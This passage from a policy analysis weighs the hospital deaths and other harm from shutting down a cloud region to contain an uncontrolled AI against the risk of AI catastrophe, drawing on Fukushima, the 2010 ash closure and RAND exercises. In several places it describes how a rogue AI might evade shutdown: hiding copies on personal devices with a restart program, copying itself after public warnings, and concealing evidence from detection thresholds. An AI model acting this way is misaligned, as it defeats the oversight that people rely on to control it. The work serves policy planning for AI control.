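In other ways a shutdown would be milder than a ransomware attack. A hospital's own scanners and monitors would keep working unless they need the cloud. Technicians wouldn't have to clean malicious software off every machine before restarting it. The government could also tell hospitals in advance when it would shut down the region and when it expected to restore it, which ransomware victims don't get to know.

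### The closest precedents for losing a cloud region

The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 came closest to a forced shutdown of a region. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, names the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay among the businesses disrupted, along with the taxi and delivery app Careem and the data company Snowflake. Further attacks damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain later in March and in April. Amazon advised customers to move their work out of its Middle East regions and said full restoration would probably take months.

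SMEX says hospitals could lose patient records, make mistakes with medicines or miss operations, but it does not report that any did. Gulf hospitals may still have been harmed. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept says even the provider may not easily be able to tell which services a data centre supports. If a patient died after a delay in a Gulf hospital, accounts of the strikes would probably never mention it.

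Repairs in the Gulf take months, but a shutdown could leave the machines intact, so the Gulf is a poor guide to how long the disruption would last. Shutting down every zone would, however, cut customers off more completely than the first strikes, which left one zone in the Emirates running. UNIDIR notes that cloud companies make contingency plans for natural disasters, not military threats. Those plans may be just as unsuited to a government deliberately disabling every zone.

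Two accidents in 2025 show how much the effects of an outage depend on what breaks. On 20 October, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted its Northern Virginia region for about 15 hours. Customers of the payment app Venmo and of Lloyds Bank in Britain had trouble using their accounts. The hardware was undamaged, so most services came back the same day. On 26 September, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 government systems offline, including postal banking. Postal banking returned within days, but many other systems took weeks, and the fire destroyed a civil-service storage drive that had no outside backup.

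A 72-hour shutdown would fall between these two accidents. It would last several times as long as the Virginia outage but, if all went well, would destroy no data.

### From a failed card payment to food, medicine and wages

When a shopper taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a request to a payment processor, which passes it through the card network to the shopper's bank. The bank's answer comes back the same way within seconds. If the processor's computers are in the disabled region, the payment fails even if the shop, the network and the bank are working. A second card won't help, because its request goes through the same processor.

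When a payment processor goes down, shops can keep selling for a while by taking cash, switching to another processor if they have a contract with one, or letting the terminal approve small payments and settle them later, at the risk that some never clear. Customers can also shop elsewhere. Shops and customers have fewer options if the region hosts banks as well as the processor, since cash machines may then stop working too.

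Most households have some food at home and are unlikely to run out in three days. The risk is to people who buy food day by day and have no cash. Shops could also run short if their ordering systems fail. Food supplies depend on computers for more than payments. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* mentions that in October 2026 hackers took remote control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled the food in them.

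Medicine is more urgent, because someone who has run out of insulin can't wait three days. A pharmacist can hand over the drug and ask for payment later, but may hesitate if the pharmacy also can't see the prescription or check that an insurer will pay. The shutdown could cause both problems at once if the pharmacy's records and its payments depend on the same region. Agreeing beforehand that pharmacists may supply essential drugs on trust would prevent much of this harm, with little downside.

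How many people an outage leaves waiting for wages depends on when in the month it happens. Employers usually send payment instructions to their bank before payday, so a mid-month outage may delay hardly anyone's pay, but one over the last three days of the month could delay it for everyone whose employer or bank uses the region. Some of those people would then miss rent or loan payments. Tully and colleagues found payroll software among the hospital systems that failed in July 2024, so nurses working through a shutdown might also be waiting for their pay.

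The US outages of November 2026 are a mild example. The Los Angeles Times reports that JPMorgan Chase's banking services went down nationwide and that the bank blamed an internal software bug. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* says transactions were delayed. For most people, a delayed payment does much less damage than one that doesn't go through for three days.

JPMorgan's failure was one of at least six at large US organisations within about a week, including a network fault that grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Officials said they had found no sign of a cyberattack, and companies blamed updates and software defects. But four days after the flights stopped, the transport secretary still couldn't give the root cause, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, said a common cause was unlikely but couldn't be ruled out. A government that saw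 several outages at once might think an uncontrolled AI had caused them, and a shutdown would then add another outage.

### How harm grows with time

A hospital can get through the first hours of an outage by putting off whatever can wait, as Mass General Brigham did. Staff still remember their patients and may have recent printouts. By the second day, the printouts are out of date, test results are piling up on paper, and more patients are new arrivals whose histories the staff don't know.

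A survey reported in ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* gives a rough idea of how long hospitals can operate safely without electronic records. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, surveyed 284 people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals. It found that 59% were confident their hospitals could do so for 24 hours, 32% for 48 hours and 14% for 72 hours.

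These people have a professional interest in bigger security budgets, and their loss of confidence doesn't measure deaths. They also may not know the answer, since 32% said their hospital had never run a full simulation of working without its systems, had only talked through the problem, or had last run a simulation too long ago for them to know when. But the decline in confidence fits what is known about how hospitals work, and suggests the third day of an outage would do more harm than the first.

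The ransomware studies cover longer periods. When an attack forces a hospital to adopt emergency procedures, they last more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Some of the deaths that McGlave and colleagues found may therefore have come after the first 72 hours. Their study doesn't break deaths down by day, so it can't show how many a three-day outage would have caused.

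Harm also continues after the systems return. Staff have to type up days of paper notes, and a copying error can hurt someone a week later. Postponed patients compete for the next free appointments. In London, blood stocks stayed low after the laboratory had recovered. If the government switched the region off again because the AI had survived, hospitals would face the second outage with tired staff and a backlog from the first.

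### A range for the 72-hour case

None of the studies above estimates how many people would die if a cloud region went down, so any figure has to be put together from evidence about other events. The table does this for a region with 20,000 hospital patients when the outage starts, the number used earlier. Assuming patients stay five days on average, these hospitals admit 4,000 people a day and 12,000 over the 72 hours.

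| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hospitals, by patients, that lose essential systems | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Added risk of death for patients already there | 0.2 points | 0.77 points | 1.87 points |
| Deaths among patients already there | 4 | 77 | 374 |
| Added risk of death for patients admitted during the outage | 0.1 points | 0.43 points | 0.54 points |
| Deaths among patients admitted during the outage | 1 | 26 | 65 |
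| Multiplier for losing neighbouring hospitals' help | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total deaths, rounded** | **5** | **100** | **900** |

The added risks in the middle and high columns come from McGlave and colleagues. The middle column uses the lower of their estimates for all attacks, and the high column uses the upper estimates, including the one for severe attacks. The low column uses about a quarter of the middle values, because 72 hours is shorter than most ransomware outages and because hospitals also treat younger people, who are less likely to die than Medicare patients. The middle column does not include this reduction, on the assumption that the loss of neighbouring hospitals roughly offsets it.

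No study supports the three shares of hospitals or the multiplier of 2, and both could easily be wrong. The low and high columns combine all the favourable or all the unfavourable assumptions, so the true number is probably not close to either end unless the table omits something large.

It leaves out people who might die at home because an ambulance came late or a pharmacy couldn't supply a drug, and people whose lives might be shortened months later by postponed cancer treatment. But if the lack of any increase in 30-day deaths means that the patients who died were already close to death, the years of life lost would be much fewer than the table suggests.

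The earlier guess of 200 deaths from a shutdown is within the range but above the middle estimate. In the 10,000-death case, where the shutdown halves the probability of disaster, the break-even probability is 0.1% if the shutdown causes 5 deaths, 2% if it causes 100 and 18% if it causes 900. In the earlier example, the probability of disaster after one alarm was 6.6%, so the government should disable the region only if it expects the shutdown to cause fewer than about 330 deaths. At the earlier rate of $9 million per death, a payment outage costing $1 billion would add the equivalent of about 110 deaths, more than doubling the middle estimate.

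The number of deaths barely affects the decision in the extinction case, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In cases where the number does matter, much of the uncertainty comes from the share of hospitals that would lose essential systems. Raising that share from 10% to 100% multiplies the deaths by ten. A government can find out the share before an emergency by asking hospitals where their systems run.

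## Past emergencies in which precaution itself caused harm

The hospital outages were mostly accidents and crimes, so no official had to decide whether they were worth it. In some other emergencies, authorities accepted harm to avert an uncertain danger. European authorities closed most of the continent's airspace in 2010 because of volcanic ash. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan evacuated hospitals and later halted its reactors. In October 2026, US agencies told organisations to take vulnerable web servers offline.

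### Fukushima: moving patients away from radiation

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next day, the government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. Nobody knew how much radiation would escape or whether the reactors would get worse. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan had no plans for a release on this scale. Only one of the four hospitals in the 20 km zone had an evacuation plan, according to *Case study of medical evacuation before and after the Fukushima Daiichi*.

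The worst losses were at Futaba Hospital, less than 5 km from the plant. *Importance of individualized disaster preparedness for hospitalized or institutionalized patients* reports that 39 of its 338 patients (11.5%) died during the evacuation, most of them bedridden or unable to move without help. Matsumoto and colleagues count 43 deaths at three hospitals immediately after evacuation and 17 more within three months. The journeys did not cause every death. *Importance of continuing health care before emergency hospital evacuation* describes an 86-year-old with pneumonia who died before his evacuation began because the hospital no longer had the staff and supplies to treat him properly.

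Better evidence comes from nursing homes. In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013) studied five homes in Minamisoma, outside the compulsory evacuation zone. The homes evacuated voluntarily within about two weeks because of radiation fears and dwindling supplies. Of the 328 residents, 75 died within the following year, a death rate 2.68 times that of the previous five years. The first move was about twice as deadly as later ones, and the distance travelled made no measurable difference.

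Residents of three of the homes left without government help. They arrived to find only floor mattresses and had no medical supplies for three days. At a fourth home, which had its own medical service and government help, mortality did not rise, but it was a rehabilitation facility, so its residents were probably less frail. At the fifth, an intensive care home that also had government help, the death rate nearly quadrupled.

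Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group that stayed put, so they couldn't separate the effect of the evacuation from the shock of the earthquake. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) compared three of the Minamisoma homes with two in nearby Soma that did not evacuate. It measured harm as the total days of life lost across 191 residents and 184 staff. Radiation doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and 100 mSv is the top of the range that international guidelines use for emergencies.

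| Scenario | Days of life lost |
|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation, as happened | 11,000 |
| Staying 90 days longer, radiation only | 27 |
| Staying, with a dose of 20 mSv | 1,100 |
| Staying, with a dose of 100 mSv | 5,800 |

Judging by the homes in Soma, about 880 of the 11,000 days lost were due to the disaster itself. Each resident therefore lost an average of about 53 days to the evacuation. If everyone had stayed 90 days longer, the staff would have accounted for 26 of the 27 days lost to radiation, because younger people have more time to develop cancer. So the evacuation mainly protected the staff from radiation, while the residents suffered nearly all the measured harm.

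The figure of 27 days leaves out other dangers of staying. *Long-term observation of mortality among inpatients evacuated from psychiatric hospitals in Fukushima* cites evidence that patients also died because they stayed in hospitals without heating, food or enough staff. Matsumoto and colleagues add that some hospitals ordered to shelter ran out of supplies and had to evacuate in a hurry.

Murakami and colleagues decline to call the evacuation a mistake, because the state of the plant was unclear at the time. A rough break-even calculation supports their position. Suppose people feared a much larger release that would give everyone in the homes 1,000 mSv. Scaling up the 100 mSv estimate gives about 58,000 days of life lost. The evacuation led to a loss of about 10,000 days, so it would have been worthwhile if the chance of such a release was above about 17%. The true threshold is probably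 lower, because very high doses do disproportionate harm. A better-prepared evacuation that led to half the loss would have halved the threshold.

### The reactors that stayed off

Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, Japan had stopped all nuclear power production, and most of its reactors stayed off for years. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised household electricity prices by up to 38% in some regions. Prices rose most where companies had relied heavily on nuclear power, and Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, 2019) used these regional differences to study the effects of higher prices. They found that people used less electricity when prices rose, especially in winter, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result.

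Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher electricity prices caused 1,280 deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28% of the population, and extrapolating to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths. They compare this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and conclude that halting the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. Like Sunstein, they criticize the precautionary principle for making people overlook the risks of the precaution.

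But this comparison can't show whether the halt was a mistake, because the accident had already happened and switching off the other reactors could only prevent future ones. If another accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, the halt would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That seems very unlikely, so the halt is hard to defend on these numbers unless officials had reason to fear a far deadlier accident. The death toll also leaves out other harm, such as the loss of people's homes.

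The size of the death toll is uncertain too. The abstract of the journal version of Neidell and colleagues' paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), no longer includes the claim that the halt killed more people than the accident. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the government's campaigns to save electricity raised mortality mainly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports the paper's estimate as 7,710 premature heat-related deaths a year. According to eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies*, only about 60% of those deaths occurred in summer.

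Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect in hot weather. Both studies could be right, since one concerns prices and the other campaigns, but their national estimates differ about sevenfold. Both conclude that saving electricity killed people. Nobody could have identified the victims individually, which may be why these deaths attracted much less attention than the accident.

### Volcanic ash over Europe

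On 14 April 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted explosively under its glacier, and winds carried unusually fine ash towards Europe. From the next day, authorities closed most of the continent's airspace. They had a frightening precedent in a 1982 British Airways flight. The 747, with 263 people on board, flew through ash from an Indonesian volcano, and all four engines failed. The pilot restarted three of them on the way down and landed by looking through a narrow strip of window that the ash had not scratched. International guidance in 2010 was to avoid all ash, however thin.

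Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues (2011), in *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles*, say that the disruption lasted seven days and affected 10 million travellers, and cite estimated losses of €1.5 billion to €2.5 billion. At the exchange rate of the time and the earlier figure of $9 million per death, those losses are equivalent to roughly 220 to 370 deaths, or about one full jumbo jet. The closure was therefore worth its financial cost if it prevented ash from killing more people than that, which is between 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 27,000 of the affected travellers.

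On 20 April, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority replaced the rule against flying in any ash with a limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air, which engine makers had accepted. In May, it allowed flights in up to 4 milligrams for limited periods. Flights resumed and no airliner crashed, but this is weak evidence that the limit was right, because the skies were becoming safer at the same time. The volcano's ash output had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100 after 18 April, and it had stopped producing the finest ash by about 20 April.

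Gislason and colleagues later examined ash collected near the volcano on 15 April. The particles were harder than aircraft windows, and so sharp that two weeks of stirring in water did not blunt them. The minerals and glass in the ash melt at or below about 1,400 °C, and the inside of a jet engine reaches 1,500 to 2,000 °C, so the ash could have melted in engines as it did in 1982. Ash from 27 April was much coarser.

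These results support the authorities' initial caution. However, the study tested the ash's properties, not its concentration over each country, so it can't show how much airspace needed to close. Gislason and colleagues proposed a set of quick tests for the next eruption, because in 2010 the authorities had no accepted way to assess the ash.

### PHP2Shell: patch or go offline

The programming language PHP runs up to 70% of the world's websites. In October 2026, its maintainers disclosed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. According to UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*, researchers had found the flaws two years earlier, but the maintainers left them unfixed because they saw no practical way to exploit them. In 2026, specialists at the security company Calif found a way with help from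 an AI model.

A working attack tool leaked on 20 October, and the maintainers released a fix the next day, earlier than planned. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that, as of that day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had not seen anyone exploit the flaws, but the National Security Agency expected attackers to do so. Both agencies told organisations to install the fix immediately or take affected systems offline until they could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same advice, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*.

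IBTimes UK reported that the emergency affected banking, airline, telecommunications and government services, as well as Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. UA.News reported that some governments and large companies temporarily closed their websites to install the updates. Neither report names a bank or gives the length of any outage, so they provide no basis for estimating the harm. Many closures were presumably short, since a site could return once its owner had installed the updates.

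ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes the head of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, as saying that the company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Amazon later found that its decoy servers had recorded attempts as early as 17 October.

It is less clear how many attacks succeeded. As of 23 October, the security company CrowdStrike had seen none, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that another security team said attackers had used the flaws to breach a European government, but the team withdrew the claim because it could not confirm the breach. On 26 October, CISA listed the flaws as actively exploited and gave federal civilian agencies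 three days to act. It did not publish full details of the attacks, according to Teknofilo's *PHP2Shell ya se explota en ataques*.

The advice looks reasonable in hindsight, because the danger was real and owners who could patch quickly did not need to stay offline for long. Its benefit is hard to measure. Cybernews reports that about 32.5 million PHP services still appeared vulnerable a week later, though some owners had probably installed a fix that left the version number unchanged. These services could act as a comparison group, and if investigators find that attackers broke into few of them, the closures probably prevented little.

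The fix was also limited because closing a flaw "does not remove an attacker or rogue AI agent that has gained access", as Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik told MeriTalk.

### Judging a disaster that did not happen

Evacuating the nursing homes at Fukushima did not change how much radiation reached them, so researchers could estimate the dose that residents avoided. The ash closure is harder to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if the grounded planes had flown. Shutting down an uncontrolled AI would be more like the ash closure. Investigators might be able to confirm from server logs that the AI had been there, but not what it would have done next, and the public might not be able to tell a successful shutdown from a false alarm.

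Hindsight can make a decision look worse or better than it was. The evacuation looks like panic because radiation doses turned out to be low, and the airspace closure looks wise because the ash turned out to be sharp, but officials knew neither fact when they had to decide. If a government evacuates people because of a 20% chance of a severe release, the evacuation will look unnecessary four times out of five, even if it was the right decision. A list of harmful precautions can also mislead, because it leaves out the times when people should have acted and didn't, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

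None of these dangers threatened humanity as a whole, so experience from them is most useful in something like the 10,000-death case, where a badly run precaution can change the answer. An uncontrolled AI might also respond to what people do, which ash and radiation can't.

### Patients, thresholds and warnings in a shutdown

The Fukushima evacuation suggests that a hospital that loses its records should usually keep its frail patients rather than send them elsewhere. At Futaba, 11.5% of patients died during the evacuation, compared with an added risk of 0.77 to 1.87 percentage points in the ransomware studies. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Futaba's patients were very frail, some would have died anyway, and the hospital was already failing. But a shutdown would normally leave a hospital's heating and staff in place. Nomura and colleagues argue that where infrastructure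 is intact, nursing homes with proper support may be able to wait until somewhere else is ready. The hospital should make an exception for patients whose treatment depends on the disabled region and move them first, ideally before the shutdown, to a place that has agreed to take them.

Officials could replace a rule such as "disable the region at any sign of an uncontrolled AI" with a measured threshold like the ash limit. The government could suspend accounts if investigators found the AI on only a few machines, and disable a zone or the whole region only if it had spread further. Aviation authorities could ask engine makers how much ash an engine tolerates, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, and an AI can hide from investigators. Any threshold would therefore be partly a guess, and officials would need to revise it as they learned more. In 2010 the authorities agreed on the ash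 limit after five days of closure, which would be far too late in the cloud-region case.

The reactors show how a precaution can outlast the emergency that prompted it. To avoid this, a shutdown order could expire after 72 hours unless officials had new evidence for renewing it, but they would need to check that the AI was gone before restoring service.

PHP2Shell also shows a difficulty with warning people. Attack attempts rose about tenfold within 45 minutes of the announcement, although the leaked tool probably caused some of the increase. Warning hospitals before a shutdown would help them protect patients, but a public warning could give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere. The government would have to use channels the AI was unlikely to be reading and accept that some hospitals would get very little notice.

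## Emergency plans and crisis exercises for an uncontrolled AI

European authorities agreed on a volcanic ash limit for flights only after five days of airspace closures, and Japan had no plan for a radiation release as large as Fukushima's. For an uncontrolled AI, some researchers and officials are trying to decide in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.

### Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder

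Gruetzemacher proposes that a government facing an AI that resists control escalate through his three classes of measures, from a single facility (Class 0) to cloud regions (Class 1) to power and production (Class 2), with each step approved by more senior officials. He borrowed the idea of an escalation ladder from Cold War nuclear strategy.

He expects Class 2 measures to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would accept that harm to prevent an existential catastrophe, but only if humanity is about to lose control of its future, the threat outweighs the near-certain harm of the shutdown, and the highest political authority approves. Officials must also verify the threat with extremely high confidence.

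This condition is much stricter than expected-value reasoning. Suppose a Class 2 shutdown would kill 10 million people and halve the probability of extinction. With 8 billion lives at stake, the break-even probability of extinction is 0.25%, ignoring the risk that the shutdown itself ends in extinction. Gruetzemacher gives no figure for "extremely high" confidence, but he surely means far more than that. The shutdown would have to kill 3.8 billion people for the break-even probability to reach 95%. Under his condition, officials may not act on weak evidence, however bad the catastrophe would be.

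Further tests take time. In the earlier example, two independent alarms made it 89% likely that the AI was there, and a third would raise this to 99.9%. If each test after the first takes a day, reaching 99.9% takes two days, and the AI may have spread by then.

Because of this delay, Gruetzemacher suggests that Class 2 may make more sense as a final measure. He adds that if officials can't reach the people who control the infrastructure, they may need a protocol that defaults to the shutdown. This seems to undo much of the safeguard, because an ordinary network fault could also make those people unreachable, and the protocol would then cause a catastrophe by mistake.

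The framework is less helpful in the cloud-region case, because Gruetzemacher defines Class 1 by the severity of the incident and sets no standard of evidence. A government with one suggestive alarm would still have to decide whether that was enough. Gruetzemacher does warn that the framework's measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

### Quick resets and long shutdowns

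Gruetzemacher recommends different measures when nobody, including the AI, intended the loss of control. For example, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can intervene. For such accidents, he proposes circuit breakers, which cut connections automatically and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range.

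One proposal is a circuit breaker that leaves systems disconnected if it fails. That is the safe default if the AI is the only danger, but in a cloud region shared with hospitals, a faulty breaker would cut them off too. A breaker that disconnected only AI workloads would avoid this, but the tools for identifying those workloads are immature.

Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone, so an AI that resists control would require a longer shutdown. He imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on people's devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts the AI once the authorities relax. Replacing the computers and networks would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

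A government facing the cloud-region decision might not know whether it was dealing with an accident or an adversary. If it planned for an accident and promised hospitals that the disruption would last no more than 72 hours, it might have to break that promise. It should probably tell them to prepare for longer, though few European hospitals in the survey mentioned earlier were confident they could manage safely for even 72 hours.

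### Would better-prepared hospitals make leaders readier to act?

Gruetzemacher argues that preparing essential services for a shutdown would reduce both the collateral harm and the risk from AI, because leaders are more likely to authorise a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. His priorities are food, medicines and backup power, and he considers such preparation politically easier than slowing AI development.

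The argument is plausible, and the preparations would also help in ordinary outages. But leaders who are more willing to act on genuine alarms will probably also be more willing to act on false ones. If preparation halved the deaths per shutdown and leaders then ordered twice as many shutdowns, the total number of deaths would stay the same. Leaders might also overestimate how well prepared hospitals are, especially if the hospitals have never held a full exercise without their systems.

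He also expects preparation to deter an AI, since a credible shutdown makes a takeover harder to plan. But he allows that an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may still take large risks, because it has nothing to gain by waiting.

### If the AI has already spread around the world

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what a government could do about an AI that has spread worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer is a scientist at RAND, a US research organisation that advises on public policy. He examines three extreme options that a state could in principle carry out quickly and alone:

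- exploding a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area
- shutting down the global internet
- releasing specialised AI tools against the uncontrolled AI

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of the options he examined for stopping an uncontrolled AI was reliable, and that all were highly uncertain and risked catastrophic collateral damage. One possible consequence is nuclear retaliation, the kind of risk that sharply raised the break-even probability in the extinction case. The internet has no central switch, and shutting it down completely would be nearly impossible without devastating economic damage. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

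A seemingly less destructive option is to release another AI. Gruetzemacher describes two of Vermeer's versions, a hunter that pursues the uncontrolled AI and "digital vermin" that multiply to compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. A government that released a hunter over a false alarm might therefore create the danger it feared.

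This suggests that if the AI runs only in one cloud region, missing a chance to contain it there could have very serious consequences, because the later options are much worse. The evidence is indirect, since a government could disable a single region without a nuclear weapon. Officials who want to act will be tempted to call every alarm the last chance, so they also need evidence that the AI hasn't already spread.

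### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also asked people to make such decisions in a simulated crisis. It ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different players each time (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Of the 50 players listed, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts. The fourth group was all officials, and the third had one official and 11 analysts.

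The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each session lasted two hours and began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players had to discuss who might have been responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another.

The organisers then moved the scenario ahead a week. They told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown, and the players had to recommend a new response.

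Smith and colleagues report that in every run, players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure to protect it. The players doubted that the United States could do this and asked how they could shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, they also wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues don't count how many players favoured each option.

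Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If an uncontrolled AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly do both at once, so if it guessed wrong, it might lose the partner it needed most. In the cloud-region case, a government that mistook a foreign intelligence operation for an AI could make a similar error with the host state.

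Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. One was to isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But this is "no-regret" only if nobody else depends on the data centre. A government could deeply regret isolating one that holds hospital records, especially if the AI turned out to be elsewhere.

Not knowing whether more attacks were coming made the players lean towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if the action was itself disruptive. Gruetzemacher's verification requirement for Class 2 favours restraint instead. The players had reason to act aggressively, because the first attack had already killed people, but real officials under similar pressure might find his requirement hard to follow.

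The players took collateral harm seriously. They expected their emergency measures to have large effects on society and the economy, and asked for estimates of those effects. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and shutdown plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on US residents. This doesn't show how they would have weighed harm to patients in other countries.

An exercise like this can show what officials would ask for in a crisis and find they didn't have, such as the list of systems that could be switched off separately, which players repeatedly requested. But four discussions can't show how often a real government would order a shutdown. The players had little time and faced no real consequences, and RAND had invited many of them because of their interest in AI or their work on it.

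The scenario also removed most of the doubt that makes the cloud-region case hard. The attack was real from the start, and the organisers eventually confirmed who was behind it. No player had to decide what to do about an alarm that was probably false. RAND plans further runs, and some may give players better tools for tracing the attack. Including a false alarm in some runs and varying the estimates of hospital deaths would show more about how people weigh the two harms.

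### California's proposed shutdown power

Most of the legal work on emergency shutdowns in California concerns models rather than the shared servers they run on. The critical infrastructure clause in the vetoed Senate Bill 1047 did not define how much disruption was too much.

It also addressed a different kind of collateral harm from that in the cloud-region case. If a hospital relies on a model to read scans, switching off the model everywhere could hurt its patients even though every server keeps running. But switching off one developer's model would not affect the hospital's records, so it would be a much milder measure than disabling a region.

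On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that revisited the bill's idea of an emergency shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order only told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory switch was feasible, as The Korea Times explains in *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), though the press called it a kill-switch order.

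The resulting recommendations went further by proposing that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could do so only if the system posed an imminent danger and its developer was unable or unwilling to contain it.

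The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would work out containment procedures with cloud providers, such as stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, and that independent specialists would test these procedures regularly. A complete shutdown would be a last resort. A shutdown order would stay in force while a company challenged it in court. This makes sense if the danger is imminent, but a successful appeal could come too late for anyone the shutdown had harmed.

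Even with this power, California might not be able to stop the AI in the cloud-region case. According to its report, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. A developer also can't switch off a stolen or escaped copy that it no longer controls. The state would then need the cloud provider's help, and it would have no authority over data centres abroad.

None of this was law by early December 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for them. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

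### What a usable threshold could look like

Neither Gruetzemacher's framework nor the California proposals, as described, set a minimum probability of catastrophe or a maximum acceptable number of deaths from a shutdown. Words such as "imminent" give officials some flexibility they need, but two officials could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a danger was imminent. The requirement that a developer has failed to contain the AI is easier to check.

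A plan could be more specific. The earlier comparison between acting at once and waiting a day for a second test was for 10,000 hospital deaths. The table makes the same comparison for other numbers of hospital deaths, assuming the AI spreads during the wait.

| Expected deaths if the region goes down | Net lives saved by acting on the first alarm | Net lives saved by requiring a second alarm |
|---|---|---|
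| 5 | 326 | 119 |
| 100 | 231 | 111 |
| 200 | 131 | 102 |
| 900 | −569 | 44 |

On these assumptions, the government should act on the first alarm if it expects the shutdown to kill fewer than about 230 people, and otherwise wait for the second. Requiring a second alarm saves lives on average across the whole range of hospital deaths estimated earlier, while acting on the first could do serious harm. If the AI stayed where it was during the wait, acting at once would be better only if the shutdown killed fewer than about 36 people.

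A real plan would need better values than these, and different rules for different regions. But the rules could be simple, such as requiring a second alarm for any region whose loss would probably kill more than 200 patients.

If the government published the whole rule, a forger would learn how much false evidence to plant, and an uncontrolled AI would learn how much evidence to hide. The government could instead publish the limit on expected deaths and say who decides, while keeping its detection methods secret and letting independent inspectors check those methods.

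## The fear that catastrophic stakes will justify any collateral damage

If a government keeps its detection methods secret, most people have to take its word that an alarm is serious. Critics of emergency shutdowns fear what a government could do with that trust. Their argument has three steps:

- If a catastrophe is large enough, preventing even a small chance of it outweighs any finite harm.
- Nobody outside the government can check in time whether the chance is real.
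- Whoever has the power to declare the emergency can therefore justify any harm at all.

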